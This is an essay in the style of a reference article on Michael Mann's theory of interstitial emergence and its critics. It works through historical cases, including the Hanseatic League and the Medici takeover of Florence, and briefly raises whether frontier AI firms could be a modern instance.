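# Interstitial emergence: how new powers grow between established institutions, and whether frontier AI firms are one

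## What is interstitial emergence?

Interstitial emergence is a term from historical sociology for the growth of new power networks between and around the edges of existing institutions, with consequences that the people running those institutions did not foresee. The British-American sociologist Michael Mann named the process in the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), a four-volume work, completed in 2013, on how people have organised power from prehistory to the present. Mann's cases are historical, and there is no consensus on whether frontier AI developers, the firms that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, are a further case.

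The spread of writing in the ancient Near East is one example. In *The autonomous power of the state*, an essay that preceded the book, Mann (1984) describes how scribes in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamian city-states used the first picture signs to record who possessed what and who owed what to the community. Under the Akkadian kings and later emperors, writing stayed inside the bureaucracy, where it helped stabilise justice and communications. Alphabetic script and parchment became common around the beginning of the first millennium BC, and the pioneers of its use were now peasant traders, village priests and trading peoples such as the Phoenicians, the Arameans and the Greeks, who were organised in loose federations of small states. From then on, these groups rivalled the despotic empires in power. Mann did not call this case "interstitial", but it fits the pattern because officials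 had developed a tool for their own use and could not stop people outside the bureaucracy from organising around it.

### Why networks outrun institutions

Mann begins his argument (pages 14 to 16 of the 1986 volume) by denying that human beings need a society in the sense sociologists commonly used, a bounded whole, roughly the size of a nation, with an economy, a culture and a government as its parts. He calls them "social, but not societal, animals". They need other people to raise children, produce and exchange goods, worship, defend what they have or plunder others, and settle disputes without constant fighting. Each purpose involves a somewhat different set of people. A trader may buy from strangers three kingdoms away, pray with his neighbours and answer to a judge whom neither the strangers nor his priest would recognise.

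Mann calls these sets of dealings networks. Here, a power network means people and organisations linked so that they can mobilise resources and coordinate action, whether or not their links follow a state's borders. In the *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Mann, Ralph Schroeder identifies Mann's most famous statement as "societies are constituted of multiple overlapping and intersecting networks of social power". The sociologist Kieran Healy's (2012) blog post *The Sources of Social Power*, named after Mann's book, quotes a passage in which Mann argues that if there is no bounded whole, it does not help to sort the causes of change into internal and external ones. Mann adds that state, culture and economy are all important networks, but they almost never coincide. It seems to follow that gaps are ordinary in social life, since a trade route or a faith will nearly always connect some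 people whom no single government, church or guild supervises.

The networks do depend on one another. Producers need shared norms, protection and courts, and soldiers need others to feed and equip them. People therefore settle their relations into stable rules, offices and organisations, a process sociologists call institutionalisation. The further this goes, the more the networks converge on something like a single society.

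Mann nevertheless saw people's restless pursuit of their goals as the driving force of history. People build networks that serve those goals more directly than settled institutions do. As they extend these networks, they go beyond what the existing rules cover. Sometimes they challenge the institutions openly. At other times they unintentionally create new relations and institutions in the gaps the rules leave, which affect the old ones in ways nobody anticipated. Mann used the word "interstitially" for this unintended route.

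The division of labour adds to the effect. Specialists in production, belief, war and government each have some control over their own means of power and can develop them partly on their own. An established order depends on these specialists, but their independence makes it hard to keep the order unchanged. Mann concluded that societies "have never been sufficiently institutionalized to prevent interstitial emergence". This claim is so broad that it needs a test before anyone can apply it to a particular case.

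Mann qualified this account in a preface to the 2012 edition. He repeated that no organisation can seal itself off from influences arising in "cracks within and between" the existing ones. In 1986 he had called his account of change "neo-episodic", meaning that major transformations come in intermittent bursts. By 2012 he saw the great turning points as meetings of several causal chains, some new and interstitial, others running through old institutions that are also changing, but more slowly. The steam engine is an example of slow change. On Mann's account, Newcomen's first engine dates from 1713, Watt began work on it in 1763, and hundreds of designers made piecemeal improvements over a century and a half. Mann also noted that a new interstitial force often appropriates bits and pieces of the existing economy or state that turn out to be unexpectedly useful.

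### Four sources of power

Mann sorted the most important networks by four sources of power. Ideological power comes from organising meaning, norms and ritual, as churches do. Economic power comes from organising production and exchange. Military power is "the social organization of concentrated lethal violence", and political power is the regulation of social life from a centre over a fixed territory, which in Mann's scheme only states possess. Separating military from political power is unusual, since most theorists treat armies as an arm of the state. Mann defended the separation by pointing to the many armed forces that states did not organise, including feudal levies, guerrillas and private merchant armies such as the British East India Company's. He gave no source permanent priority over the others. Schroeder stresses that all four need an organisation to have any effect, so a doctrine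 has no influence without a church, party or other network to carry it.

### Despotic and infrastructural power

How much room a new network has to grow depends a good deal on the state around it. Mann's 1984 essay distinguishes two kinds of state power, and this distinction has become his best-known contribution. Despotic power is a ruler's capacity to act without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is a state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. Schroeder describes them as power "over" society and power "through" it.

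Mann illustrated the difference with the Red Queen, who can have anyone nearby beheaded but has difficulty reaching subjects who are out of sight. Many historical emperors likewise had few limits on their power in principle but weak means of enforcing it. A modern democratic government, by contrast, cannot lawfully kill or expropriate its opponents, but it can enforce its will within the day almost anywhere in its territory. It can also assess and tax incomes at source, which according to Mann no state could do before about 1850. Combining the two dimensions gives four types of state.

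| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Assyria, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

These are ideal types, and Mann placed real states in them only approximately. For instance, he thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural reach for despotic power, and that neither mobilised its population in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

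Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no overall direction. Mann's essay contains several reasons to doubt that this growth has closed the gaps, although in it he was explaining why states are independent, not how their rivals rise.

One reason is that states have no monopoly on the techniques their reach depends on. Literacy, coinage, standard weights and fast communications help officials to govern, but they also help other people to organise. These techniques spread from states to other groups and from other groups to states. Writing passed from temple stores to traders, while the Soviet state ran communications, surveillance and accounting systems similar to those that capitalist firms had pioneered. Mann found virtually no technique in the history of power that necessarily belongs either to the state or to the groups outside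 it.

Another reason is that states and other networks of power have different shapes. A state's commands run outwards from a centre and stop at its border, while a firm controls a specialised function and extends it wherever it finds demand. In Mann's example, General Motors rules the assembly of cars and some of the economic prospects of its workers, shareholders and customers, but not the territory around Detroit. Religious and political ideas travel along lines of communication through states and often across their borders. Even a government with great infrastructural power therefore deals with networks whose boundaries do not match its own.

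The essay also argues that capitalist democracies are strong in relation to individuals and weaker groups but "feeble in relation to dominant groups", at least by comparison with most historical states. High infrastructural power does not by itself mean that a government can command its largest companies. It may have the offices, records and police to carry out a decision but lack the freedom to make it against the wishes of powerful groups.

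### What Mann took from Marx and Mosca

Mann credited earlier writers with the idea that power keeps slipping away from those who hold it. Karl Marx argued that the forces of production continually outgrow existing class relations, giving rise to new classes. The Italian theorists Vilfredo Pareto and Gaetano Mosca extended the model to include elites whose power rests on resources other than wealth. In a passage Mann quotes, Mosca wrote that the ruling class is dislocated when a new source of wealth develops, when knowledge gains practical importance, when an old religion declines or a new one is born, or when new ideas spread. Mosca compared the result to osmosis, with people continually passing between the upper classes and parts of the lower.

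Mann kept this mechanism but argued that Marx and Mosca were both wrong to write as if elites rose and fell within a single social space. Marx's own description of the bourgeoisie growing in the "pores" of feudal society does not fit that assumption. In Mann's account, townspeople who lived by trade linked up with landowners, tenant farmers and rich peasants, and treated the resources of all of them as commodities. This connected people whom feudal arrangements had not connected in that way, and it created two overlapping networks. One was bounded by the territory of the medium-sized state. The other, which the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein called the "world system", was far more extensive. On this reading, the bourgeois revolution created new societies, whereas the usual account is that it changed the character of an old one.

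Marx and Mann differ less than Mann suggested. In an 1848 passage quoted by the Marxist theorist Alex Callinicos, Marx wrote that the revolutions of 1648 and 1789 proclaimed the political order of a new European society, rather than representing the victory of a particular class over the old political order. In this new society, bourgeois ownership had defeated feudal ownership and competition had defeated the guild. Marx, too, was therefore describing a new order and not merely new rulers. But he still saw one order succeeding another, with property relations as the main cause. Mann saw several overlapping networks that don't add up to one order, and he allowed that belief, force or government might lead the change.

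The disagreement with Mosca is sharper. His list of causes is as broad as Mann's and includes religion and knowledge, but in his account they change who belongs to the ruling class. Mann was interested in changes to the connections between people: who trades with whom, who obeys whom, and over what distance.

### What the term does not cover

A change of elite is therefore the easiest thing to mistake for interstitial emergence. When one dynasty overthrows another, different people give the orders, but they may give them through the same offices to the same taxpayers. In interstitial emergence, the same dynasty can rule for generations while merchants, priests or lawyers build relations that the king's officials barely notice. The two processes can also occur together, as when the leaders of a new network buy titles or marry into the old aristocracy. A historian who looked only at who held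 high positions would then record some social mobility but miss the new network.

Interstitial emergence also differs from revolution from below. Rebels who attack an institution know what they are opposing, so they belong under Mann's heading of open challenge. The people in an interstitial network may have no quarrel with the established order, and they need not be poor. Landowners, who did well under feudalism, were among those who joined the bourgeois networks. Interstitial growth may lead to revolution later, when the new groups find that the old rules obstruct them, but we can infer little from the rebels' intentions about what the people who built the network intended.

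Interstitial emergence is hardest to distinguish from delegated power, such as that of a governor whom an emperor appoints to collect taxes and whose authority lasts only as long as the emperor's favour. Mann's essay does not contrast the two directly, but its four types of state suggest a way to do so. In the authoritarian type, all significant power passes through the state's chain of command, and ambitious groups compete to control that chain. In the feudal type, kings governed largely through magnates, clerics and towns that provided their own means of administration under contract. Some lords took over justice and the raising of troops from a weak crown, using resources the crown did not supply, and so became what Mann called "mini-states".

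A reasonable way to tell the cases apart is to ask what remains if the ruler withdraws the grant. A dismissed governor loses his taxes and soldiers. A trading town that loses its royal charter may suffer badly, but it still has its ships, credit and customers abroad. Many organisations fall between the two, and their position can change. An organisation that begins with a ruler's licence may acquire its own revenue, staff and even troops, so knowing that a state created or favoured it does not settle whether it later became a power network in its own right.

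## How does a network that starts in a gap come to change states, and how can the claim be tested?

Mann's argument implies a sequence for interstitial emergence, though he never set it out as a list of steps. It begins with a need that existing institutions do not meet, or an activity they do not supervise. Some people find a way of organising that meets the need and extend it to people under other rulers or in other trades. Older institutions begin to use what this network supplies, and in time rely on it. They then change their offices, laws or sources of revenue to keep the supply or to control it.

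In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, the American sociologist Domhoff retells a military example from Mann's first volume. In medieval Europe, armoured horsemen had the advantage in war, and nobles had little need of a state because they could hold their land and control the peasants on it with their own forces. Between 1302 and 1315, disciplined foot soldiers with spears in close formation defeated mounted nobles in a series of battles, including Courtrai in 1302, where Flemish townsmen beat French knights. Nobles could no longer rely on their own forces, so they turned to the state to raise standing armies of full-time infantry. Later, heavy artillery could destroy castles. After that, only states with large armies survived, and they needed the loyalty of lords and merchants to pay for them. The townsmen at Courtrai had not intended any of this, and kings probably gained more from the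 new way of fighting than the people who pioneered it.

People with an unmet need can achieve little unless they also have the practical means to organise. Mann wrote that the four sources of power matter because of "the particular organizational means each possesses", and not because people desire wealth or salvation more strongly than other things. He called this the "logistics" of power. For most of history, an army could carry only enough food for a march of 50 to 60 miles and then had to live off the countryside. Economic networks were even more local for the first 2,500 years of Western civilisation. A network's growth across boundaries therefore depends on things like credit, transport and record-keeping, and historians can usually find out whether it had them.

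A network gains influence over a state when the state comes to depend on it, because people can convert one kind of power into another. Domhoff compares power to energy in physics, since wealth can buy political influence and a religious following can become an army. But dependence usually runs both ways. In Mann's theory, only states can supply regulation and courts for long periods, so a growing network tends to need states while they come to need it. The main dispute is often over which side needs the other more.

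Mann used a railway image for the last step. Max Weber had compared ideas to switchmen, who determine which track people's interests will carry them along. Mann objected that someone has to lay the tracks first. He compared the sources of power to track-laying vehicles, each laying track of its own gauge. At a few moments in history, one of them lays a new line and the rest of society has to convert to its gauge. With fourteenth-century infantry, for example, royal finances had to adapt to the cost of standing armies. Mann used a different image for the earlier steps in *Interstitial Emergence*, the passage in which he names the process. There, people are "tunneling ahead" beneath the settled networks, and we see them most clearly when they surface with a rival arrangement of power.

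### Where new ways of organising come from

Neither image explains how people arrive at a new way of organising. The sociologists John Padgett and Walter Powell give a more exact account in *The Emergence of Organizations and Markets* (2012), a volume of fourteen case studies that runs from medieval Florence to Silicon Valley. They argue that people seldom invent an organisation from nothing. In "transposition and refunctionality", one of the eight mechanisms they identify, someone carries a practice or a tie from one network into another, where it serves a different purpose. This can happen because the same people belong to several networks at once. A Florentine banker in the time of the Medici was also a guild member, a neighbour and a son-in-law.

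The biotechnology industry is one of their modern cases. Its first firms combined elements of science, finance and commerce that had previously belonged to different organisations. Scientists brought habits from university laboratories into investor-funded companies. The firms then grew into regional clusters. Patenting, a commercial practice, spread back along the same ties into the universities and changed one of the institutions that the founders came from.

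To explain why some new combinations last, Padgett and Powell borrow the idea of autocatalysis from chemistry. A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up in it. In an autocatalytic set, the reactions produce their own catalysts. Substance A helps to form B, B helps to form C, and C helps to form A. As long as raw materials keep arriving, the set renews itself, even though every molecule eventually breaks down. The idea comes from research on the origin of life, where it could explain how a self-maintaining system arose without a designer.

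A trading house can work in the same way. Apprentices learn bookkeeping, accurate books allow the partners to trust agents in distant towns, the agents bring in business, and the profits pay for new apprentices. The house can outlive all its founders. But if the books become unreliable, the partners lose control of the agents and the rest soon fails. Padgett and Powell intend this as more than a metaphor, and their volume includes computer models in which production skills survive or die out depending on whether exchanges between firms keep renewing them. In the long run, they say, "relations make actors". People first form ties for their own reasons, and the pattern of ties later creates positions, such as branch manager or venture capitalist, that nobody could have held before.

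They also distinguish an innovation that improves one organisation from an invention whose effects cascade into many others. A cascade is likely when the new organisation's people and practices also belong to older ones, because a change in one loop then disturbs the next. This resembles Mann's argument from dependence to institutional change, but it specifies the links that a researcher should look for.

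Reviewing the book, James Baron (2014) wanted theories that could predict the path of such changes and studies whose results others could compare. Özge Dilaver Kalkan (2013), another reviewer, doubted that the theory leaves enough room for people to act independently once relations have "made" them. Padgett and Powell improve on Mann's description of how new organisations form, but their theory does not let us forecast which ones will matter.

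### Hindsight and selection

A sceptic may say that historians find gaps only in hindsight. They see that merchants or priests became powerful, look back to where those groups started, and call that place a gap. Mann's image of tunnelling partly supports this objection, since tunnellers are hardest to see when noticing them would be most useful.

The best reply is to describe the gap without mentioning what later grew in it. A historian can ask what the authorities of the time taxed, licensed, judged and policed. Mann did something like this for the royal government of 1505. The king paid for his household and a few counsellors, administered the highest level of justice, regulated trade across his borders, issued coins and occasionally fought a war. Domhoff quotes Mann's estimate that all this "almost certainly involved less than one percent of national wealth". An observer in 1505 could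 in principle have seen how much of life went on without the state, but could not have known which group would make most use of the gap. A gap identified in this way is therefore evidence only of opportunity.

Selection bias is a more serious problem. Successful networks leave large archives and attract historians, while most failures are forgotten. If hundreds of networks grew in gaps for every one that changed a state, we could infer very little about a network's prospects from the fact that it grew in a gap.

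Mann did look at failures, and found many prehistoric groups that seemed close to developing cities, ceremonial centres and writing but fell back or stayed as they were. Civilisation arose independently in only four or five places. Mann thought one reason for the failures may have been that ordinary people could still resist their leaders or move to another group. Domhoff adds a comparison with China, which had agricultural surpluses and wide trading networks, but on his account the state always controlled them. In medieval Europe, many small and weak states left more room for private property and trade. If the contrast holds, trade alone was not enough, and the weakness of the surrounding states made a difference. But Domhoff covers several thousand years of Chinese history in a few sentences, and a specialist would probably add exceptions.

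There may never be enough cases to test the claim statistically. Mann argued that large societies have been connected for so long that few count as separate cases, and that comparisons across distant periods mislead because levels of power differ so much. His critics therefore cannot calculate a rate of failure, and people who use his idea cannot calculate the odds that present-day AI developers will follow the same course as medieval merchants, though the comparison can suggest what to look for.

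### Prediction and rival explanations

Other objections concern what the concept explains. Schroeder asks what the "lever" was in the change to modern society and finds three answers in Mann. The first is a long process in England that began well before industry. The second is the industrial revolutions, but these rest on science and technology, which Mann's four sources do not explain. The third is a chain in which military competition strengthens the state, the state promotes economic growth, and growth extends the state's reach into society. Schroeder thinks this chain may be closest to the truth, but he finds it unsatisfying because it does not take us from history to a theory of society. In his introduction to a second volume of essays in 2016, he reports a similar complaint from Monica Prasad, who said, in effect, that Mann's general theory adds little to economists' explanations of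 the 2008 financial crisis.

Mann's defenders reply that he never offered a predictive theory. In *The evolution of the sources of social power, and some extensions*, Heiskala (2016) describes Mann's concepts as ideal types, meaning simplified models for interpreting particular social processes, and says that Mann is "not a grand theorist". Mann himself called Europe's rise "a series of giant coincidences" and thought that social scientists could achieve only limited, conditional generalisations. This is a fair answer to Prasad, since an account of slow change over centuries need not explain a single banking crisis. But the more coincidence a theory allows, the fewer outcomes could count against it. If interstitial emergence is to be more than a name for things that have already happened, its users have to state beforehand what would make them conclude that it doesn't apply to a case.

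Several contributors to the 2006 volume thought that Mann neglected ideas. Joseph Bryant made the criticism about early Christianity, Philip Gorski about religion in the growth of the modern state, and Jack Snyder about Islamist and other movements. Schroeder replies that ideas need an organisation, a rule Mann applied to the French Revolution. The Revolution had less ideological influence abroad than one might expect because its networks could not carry the message far, and France's defeat in 1815 confined it further. This reply works less well for science. Jack Goldstone objected that scientific knowledge is missing from Mann's account of the rise of the West, and Schroeder agrees. Heiskala proposes replacing Mann's four sources of power with six: natural, artefactual, cultural, economic, military and political. Under Mann's original scheme, a network whose main resource is technical knowledge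 would count as economic, and an analyst might overlook what distinguishes it from other businesses.

Marxists explain many of the same events more simply. In their view, landowners and merchants did what profited them and shaped the state to suit their property, and the idea of gaps adds nothing. Mann answers that people with a common interest can do little about it unless they can organise over a wide area. Poor people have had reasons to oppose the rich in most periods, but Domhoff notes that class conflict was important only in some, such as ancient Greece, early Rome and the capitalist era, because those without property usually found it hard to organise. Mann's theory also allows for class rule. He called an economic class "ruling" when it had monopolised the other sources of power, and Domhoff, who supports the theory, concludes that this has happened in the United States. The two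 sides therefore disagree about whether to assume class dominance from the start or establish it in each case.

According to Schroeder, another school of scholars, which includes Theda Skocpol, Charles Tilly and Goldstone, stresses military competition, and Mann agrees with them that the state's functions were mainly military and geopolitical up to the French Revolution. War might then have transformed states whether or not new networks were growing around them. The changes of the nineteenth century are harder to explain by war. Military spending and manpower peaked, relative to society, at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, but states then acquired many new functions, and groups in society gained more influence over the state.

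If war alone explains why states change, states under similar military pressure should change in similar ways, whatever networks surround them. If class interest is sufficient, groups with the same interest should have similar effects, whether or not they can organise. Where the record fits neither prediction, a new network becomes a better explanation.

### A five-part test

The five questions below are an interpretation of Mann's argument. Mann did not propose them as a test, and he might not accept all of them. They are meant to allow a case to fail.

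| | Question | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Did the network begin outside the control of the main institutions? | Its founders acted without their orders or close supervision | A ruler designed, staffed and directed it |
| Means | Does it have its own means of organising? | It can replace its money, people and skills through its own activity | It stops working when a patron withdraws support |
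| Reach | Does it cross the boundaries of those institutions? | It links people who answer to different authorities | It operates within one chain of command |
| Dependence | Do the institutions depend on it? | They could not replace it soon at a bearable cost | They could change supplier or do the work themselves |
| Change | Have they changed form because of it? | They have new offices, laws, revenues or ways of recruiting that they adopted in response | They have only changed a policy, or were already changing for other reasons |

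The conditions about origin, means and reach concern what the network is, while those about dependence and change concern its effects. A smuggling ring may meet the first three for decades without changing any government. It has grown in a gap, but without the effects that made Mann interested in such growth. An organisation that outgrows the ruler who created it does not meet the condition about origin but may meet all the others.

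The claim can hold for some institutions and not others, so any verdict should specify which institutions changed and when. The early biotechnology firms, for example, came out of universities, so they were only partly outside established institutions. But they crossed the boundary between academic science and business, and universities changed their practices as a result. That is reasonable evidence of interstitial emergence within science and industry, but it is not evidence that the firms reorganised the state.

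A state's dependence on a network is easy to overstate. A government may buy a great deal from a firm, and the firm's managers may have good reasons to describe themselves as essential, but the government may still have alternatives. The best evidence of dependence comes from disputes and interruptions, when officials try to do without the network and either manage or fail. The main difficulty in testing whether a network changed a state is establishing causation. A new ministry that opens soon after a network becomes important may have been created because of a war or an election. Officials' explanations at the time of why they made the change can help, as can comparisons with similar states where the network was absent.

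### Five endings

The history of a new network tends to end in one of five ways. The terms below describe what happens to the network's independence in each.

- Absorption: the new network becomes a recognised part of the existing order.
- Capture of the state: the network takes over the state and rules through it.
- Subordination: the network survives for a time but loses its independence to the state by law.
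- Suppression: rulers destroy the network or seize its assets.
- Displacement: a better organised rival takes over what the network did.

Absorption and subordination can look alike, because in both the network gains legal status. One difference is that an absorbed network still largely chooses its own leaders and sets its own rules, whereas a subordinated one takes instructions from officials. A network has captured the state only if it can direct what the state does. Having members in public office is not enough, since officials from a merchant family may enforce the king's policy against other merchants.

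These endings can follow one another. Domhoff describes how armed outsiders repeatedly conquered China, ruled it with a monopoly on violence and then assimilated into Chinese society, which is capture followed by absorption. A state may also subordinate a network by law and later suppress it, or a network may lose its business to a rival after centuries of official recognition. A network's apparent ending can therefore depend on when the historian's account stops.

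A network can also disappear while the changes it caused remain. Royal armies adopted the kind of fighting that Flemish townsmen had used so well at Courtrai, and displaced the independent town militias as a military power. The states kept the taxes and administrators that had supported those armies.

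## How did merchants grow between medieval rulers, and how did their power end?

The Flemish townsmen who won at Courtrai lived largely by making cloth, which merchants sold across Europe. These merchants are the standard example of people who gained power in the gaps between medieval rulers. Their networks crossed many borders, and some merchants grew rich enough to lend money to kings or fight them. Their power ended in different ways. The trading towns of northern Germany formed the Hanseatic League, which defeated the king of Denmark in 1370 but held its last general meeting in 1669. The Medici, a family of bankers, took control of Florence in 1434 and founded a dynasty.

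### Trade under many lords

A twelfth-century merchant crossing France or Germany passed through many small jurisdictions. *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, by the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt (1994), gathers historians' estimates of the obstacles. Northern France had about 300 codes of customary law. About 300 minters struck coins in France and perhaps 600 in Germany, and a lord could reduce the precious metal in his coins without warning. By the late Middle Ages, England may have had 25,000 local variations in weights and measures. Lords charged traders for using the local measures, and some lords manipulated the measures for profit. Feudal courts might decide a case by combat, and nobles had the right to noble judges, so a townsman who was owed money could expect little help.

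None of this mattered much while most people ate what they grew and bartered the rest nearby. But from the late eleventh century, farmers cleared forests, invasions became rarer and long-distance trade revived. Towns grew, and townspeople needed enforceable contracts and property they could sell outright. Feudal law provided neither well, because a holding came with obligations to a lord that the holder could not simply pass on to a buyer.

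Weak, divided government made trade expensive, but it also protected merchants by giving them some bargaining power. Spruyt contrasts Europe with the great empires, where most trade took place within one ruler's borders and an overtaxed trader could do little except give up trading. European merchants made separate deals with many lords, paying for landing rights, safe passage and protection. If a lord broke his word, the merchant could take his goods through another lord's territory.

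### Merchant law, credit and partnership

Merchants provided much of the missing order themselves. They developed merchant law, a set of customs about sales, debts and contracts that they applied in their own courts at fairs and ports. These courts could decide a case before the parties left town, and a trader who ignored a judgment risked losing his reputation and his place at the fair. Some legal historians doubt that merchant law was ever a single uniform system, since practice varied from town to town, but merchants did settle many disputes without a lord's court.

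They also found ways to trade without travelling with their money. A Florentine who needed to pay for wool in London could give florins to a banker in Florence, who wrote an order telling a partner in London to pay out a sum in sterling some weeks later. With this order, called a bill of exchange, nobody had to carry coins across the Alps. The banker could also hide his profit in the exchange rate, which helped him get around the Church's ban on interest. In a common type of partnership, an investor who stayed at home supplied the capital, another merchant took the goods abroad, and they shared the profit. *Economic Credit in Renaissance Florence* (Padgett and McLean, 2011) reports that economic historians usually explain the city's early lead in international banking by such inventions, along with double-entry bookkeeping and commercial courts. Because the merchants' credit depended on partners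 in other countries, a lord could not take it over, even if he closed his road to them.

Trust was still scarce, so traders preferred to deal with relatives and people from their own region. The Hanseatic towns turned this preference into a rule. According to Spruyt, they forbade their merchants to marry outsiders, and a merchant who formed a business partnership with an outsider could lose two fingers.

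### The Hanseatic League and its war with Denmark

The Hanseatic League, or Hansa, grew out of groups of German traders who travelled together for safety. *The rise and fall of the Hanseatic League*, in Works in Progress, describes how they combined first to bargain with foreign rulers, then to act together and defend one another. Over the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, the traders' home towns took over the leadership, and Lübeck was the most important of them. Spruyt puts the membership at 160 to 200 towns, which together monopolised most of the northern trade. The league had large trading posts at Novgorod, Bergen, Bruges and London, where German merchants lived under their own rules. From 1356, delegates from the towns met irregularly in a general assembly, the diet, but the league had no permanent government, treasury or army.

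Its main weapon was the blockade. Norway imported much of its grain from the Baltic, and when German towns stopped the shipments in 1284, the Norwegian king soon had to make concessions.

Denmark was a more dangerous opponent because it controlled the passage between the Baltic and the North Sea. In 1361 King Valdemar IV conquered the island of Gotland with its rich trading town of Visby, and the next year he defeated a Hanseatic fleet. In 1367 the towns met at Cologne and formed a new alliance against Denmark. The alliance included Dutch towns outside the league and fought alongside Sweden, Mecklenburg, Holstein and rebel Danish nobles. The towns paid for their ships with a special duty on their own trade, and in 1368 they captured Copenhagen. Under the Peace of Stralsund, signed in May 1370, Denmark confirmed their trading privileges. It also handed over castles on the coast of Scania,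 now in southern Sweden, for fifteen years, along with two-thirds of the area's revenue. Scania had one of the largest herring markets in Europe.

The towns could win without a standing government because they wanted favourable terms of trade and had little interest in ruling Denmark. They only needed to raise money and ships for a few years, and their princely allies supplied further forces. They did not set up a permanent treasury or command after the victory, and they returned the castles to Denmark in 1385.

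The league later lost its position where a prince had become strong enough to challenge it. Novgorod was a self-governing republic when the Germans set up their post there. Moscow annexed it in 1478, and in 1494 Ivan III closed the post, arrested the merchants and confiscated their goods. The post reopened twenty years later but never regained its importance.

In England the process took longer. Privileges exempted Hanseatic merchants from parliamentary statutes, and after a naval war the merchants secured them again in the Treaty of Utrecht of 1474. English traders, including the Merchant Adventurers, a company with a royal charter, resented these privileges. The government revoked them in 1552, then restored some, and in 1598 Elizabeth I closed the Hanseatic post in London. By then English merchants could ship the country's cloth themselves, so the crown could offend the Germans without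 needing them to carry it.

### Why kings outlasted the league

In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), which develops his argument at book length, Spruyt denies that the state system was inevitable. Leagues of towns, Italian city-states and kingdoms all succeeded feudalism, and all seemed viable around 1300. A sovereign territorial state, such as France or England, had definite borders and a ruler with final authority inside them. An Italian city-state had borders, but its subject towns, guilds and nobles kept much of their own jurisdiction. The Hansa, a league of towns, had neither borders nor a final authority, and Spruyt traces three weaknesses to this.

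The league struggled to make its members contribute. Every town gained if the league won a war or a trade dispute, whether or not it had sent money and ships. Unlike a king, who could tax a reluctant town, the league could do little except expel it. Saxon towns were slow to help Lübeck and its neighbours against Denmark, and the league once briefly expelled even Lübeck and Hamburg.

It also failed to standardise measures and coinage. Towns profited from their own measures and saw no reason to give them up, and several attempts at a common coinage collapsed. The French kings declared royal money the realm's only currency, and the number of mints fell from about 300 to 30 by the early fourteenth century. They did much worse with weights and measures, and were still issuing edicts on them in 1579. Spruyt's contrast is therefore stronger for money and courts than for measures.

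The league's most serious weakness was that foreign rulers could not rely on its promises. The diet negotiated treaties, but each town decided whether to ratify them. English ministers therefore could not be sure whom a treaty with the league would bind, whereas they knew this when they dealt with the king of France. In 1437 the Prussian towns refused to sign a peace with England, yet the league insisted that they should still receive England's concessions. When the English complained of piracy, the league answered that it had no control over individual towns. In the sixteenth century, English negotiators asked for a list of members to tell which ships were entitled to the privileges. The league refused, fearing that the crown would make separate deals with individual towns.

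According to Spruyt, kingdoms then displaced the league because they mobilised more resources, German princes copied their administration, and towns left the league to gain a prince's protection or become small states. Governments also preferred to deal with others organised like themselves. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the league but admitted Lübeck, Hamburg and Bremen as individual cities. These cities were much weaker than the league had been at its height, so material strength alone cannot explain who was admitted.

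Merchants had helped bring this about. Townspeople wanted uniform money and reliable courts, and kings provided both, partly in return for the towns' support and capital. Royal law gradually replaced the law that merchants had administered themselves. As in Mann's account of interstitial emergence, people pursuing their own business helped strengthen institutions that later restricted them.

### Shifting trade, the Dutch and war

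Other historians put more weight on changes in trade. Herring became scarcer off Scania, Atlantic routes became more important, and Dutch shippers offered cheaper transport. Dutch towns had been the league's allies in 1367, but by the 1430s Holland was competing for the Baltic trade and went to war with Lübeck and its neighbours. The Treaty of Copenhagen of 1441 gave the Dutch access to the Baltic. They then used larger ships to take a growing share of the trade in grain, salt and fish. On this view, even a well-governed league would have lost business to carriers with lower costs.

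Spruyt accepts that these changes mattered, but they do not refute his argument. Some of the league's Dutch members were reluctant to act against Holland and Zeeland, and the Prussian towns, which sold grain to the Dutch, stayed out of the war. The league found Dutch competition harder to resist because it could not impose a common policy. But Spruyt needs the changes in trade and politics to explain the timing of the league's decline. The league had much the same loose organisation when it won in 1370, so its organisation became a fatal handicap only as its rivals improved.

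The Dutch Republic, which became the leading commercial power of the seventeenth century, is an awkward case for him because it was not very centralised. Its provinces kept their own taxes and considerable independence. But it had a recognisable territory and a permanent assembly that conducted foreign policy, and foreign governments could make treaties with it. Its success suggests that reliable commitments mattered more than internal uniformity.

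War alone probably does not explain the end of merchant power, because it put pressure on kingdoms, leagues and city-states, and they did not all develop in the same direction. Larger states could raise larger armies, but Spruyt points out that size was long a poor guide to strength. By some estimates Genoa could raise 40,000 soldiers in 1295, while the French standing army of the mid-fifteenth century had about 14,000. Around 1450, the revenue of Venice and its mainland territories was 60 per cent higher than that of France. The Hansa's decline did not follow from any particular defeat, and many tiny principalities survived into the nineteenth century. Spruyt makes a good case that organisation affected how these powers responded to war, although he compares only a few types of organisation in one part of the world.

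### How the Medici took over Florence

Florence had no king, and merchants had largely won control of it long before the Medici did. In 1293 the city's non-noble citizens excluded a group of violent noble clans from high office. The Medici victory of 1434 still lets us ask whether wealth from a cross-border network was enough to capture a government, although it looks at first like a mere change of elite because merchants already held power.

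In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) studied 215 politically prominent families, meaning clans with a common surname. They had evidence of at least one marriage or business tie for 92 of these families. They coded nine kinds of relationship, including marriages, partnerships, bank employment and personal loans, taking most of the information from the historian Dale Kent's book on the Medici. They compared the families' wealth using the city's 1427 tax survey.

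The Medici's supporters and opponents were surprisingly similar, and neither wealth nor neighbourhood reliably separated them. The median supporter had 20,874 florins and the median opponent 21,053, while neutral families had about 9,000. The Medici had a reputation as champions of the "new men", families that had only recently gained the right to hold office, but many of their supporters came from old families. The opponents, whom Padgett and Ansell call the oligarchs, differed mainly in having very few new men.

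The pattern of ties separated the two sides much better. Padgett and Ansell sorted the families into blocks whose members had similar marriage and business relations with outsiders. Families in one set of blocks had regular access to the rest of the elite only through the Medici, and 93 per cent of these families actively supported the Medici. Of the families in other blocks that took a side, 82 per cent joined the oligarchs.

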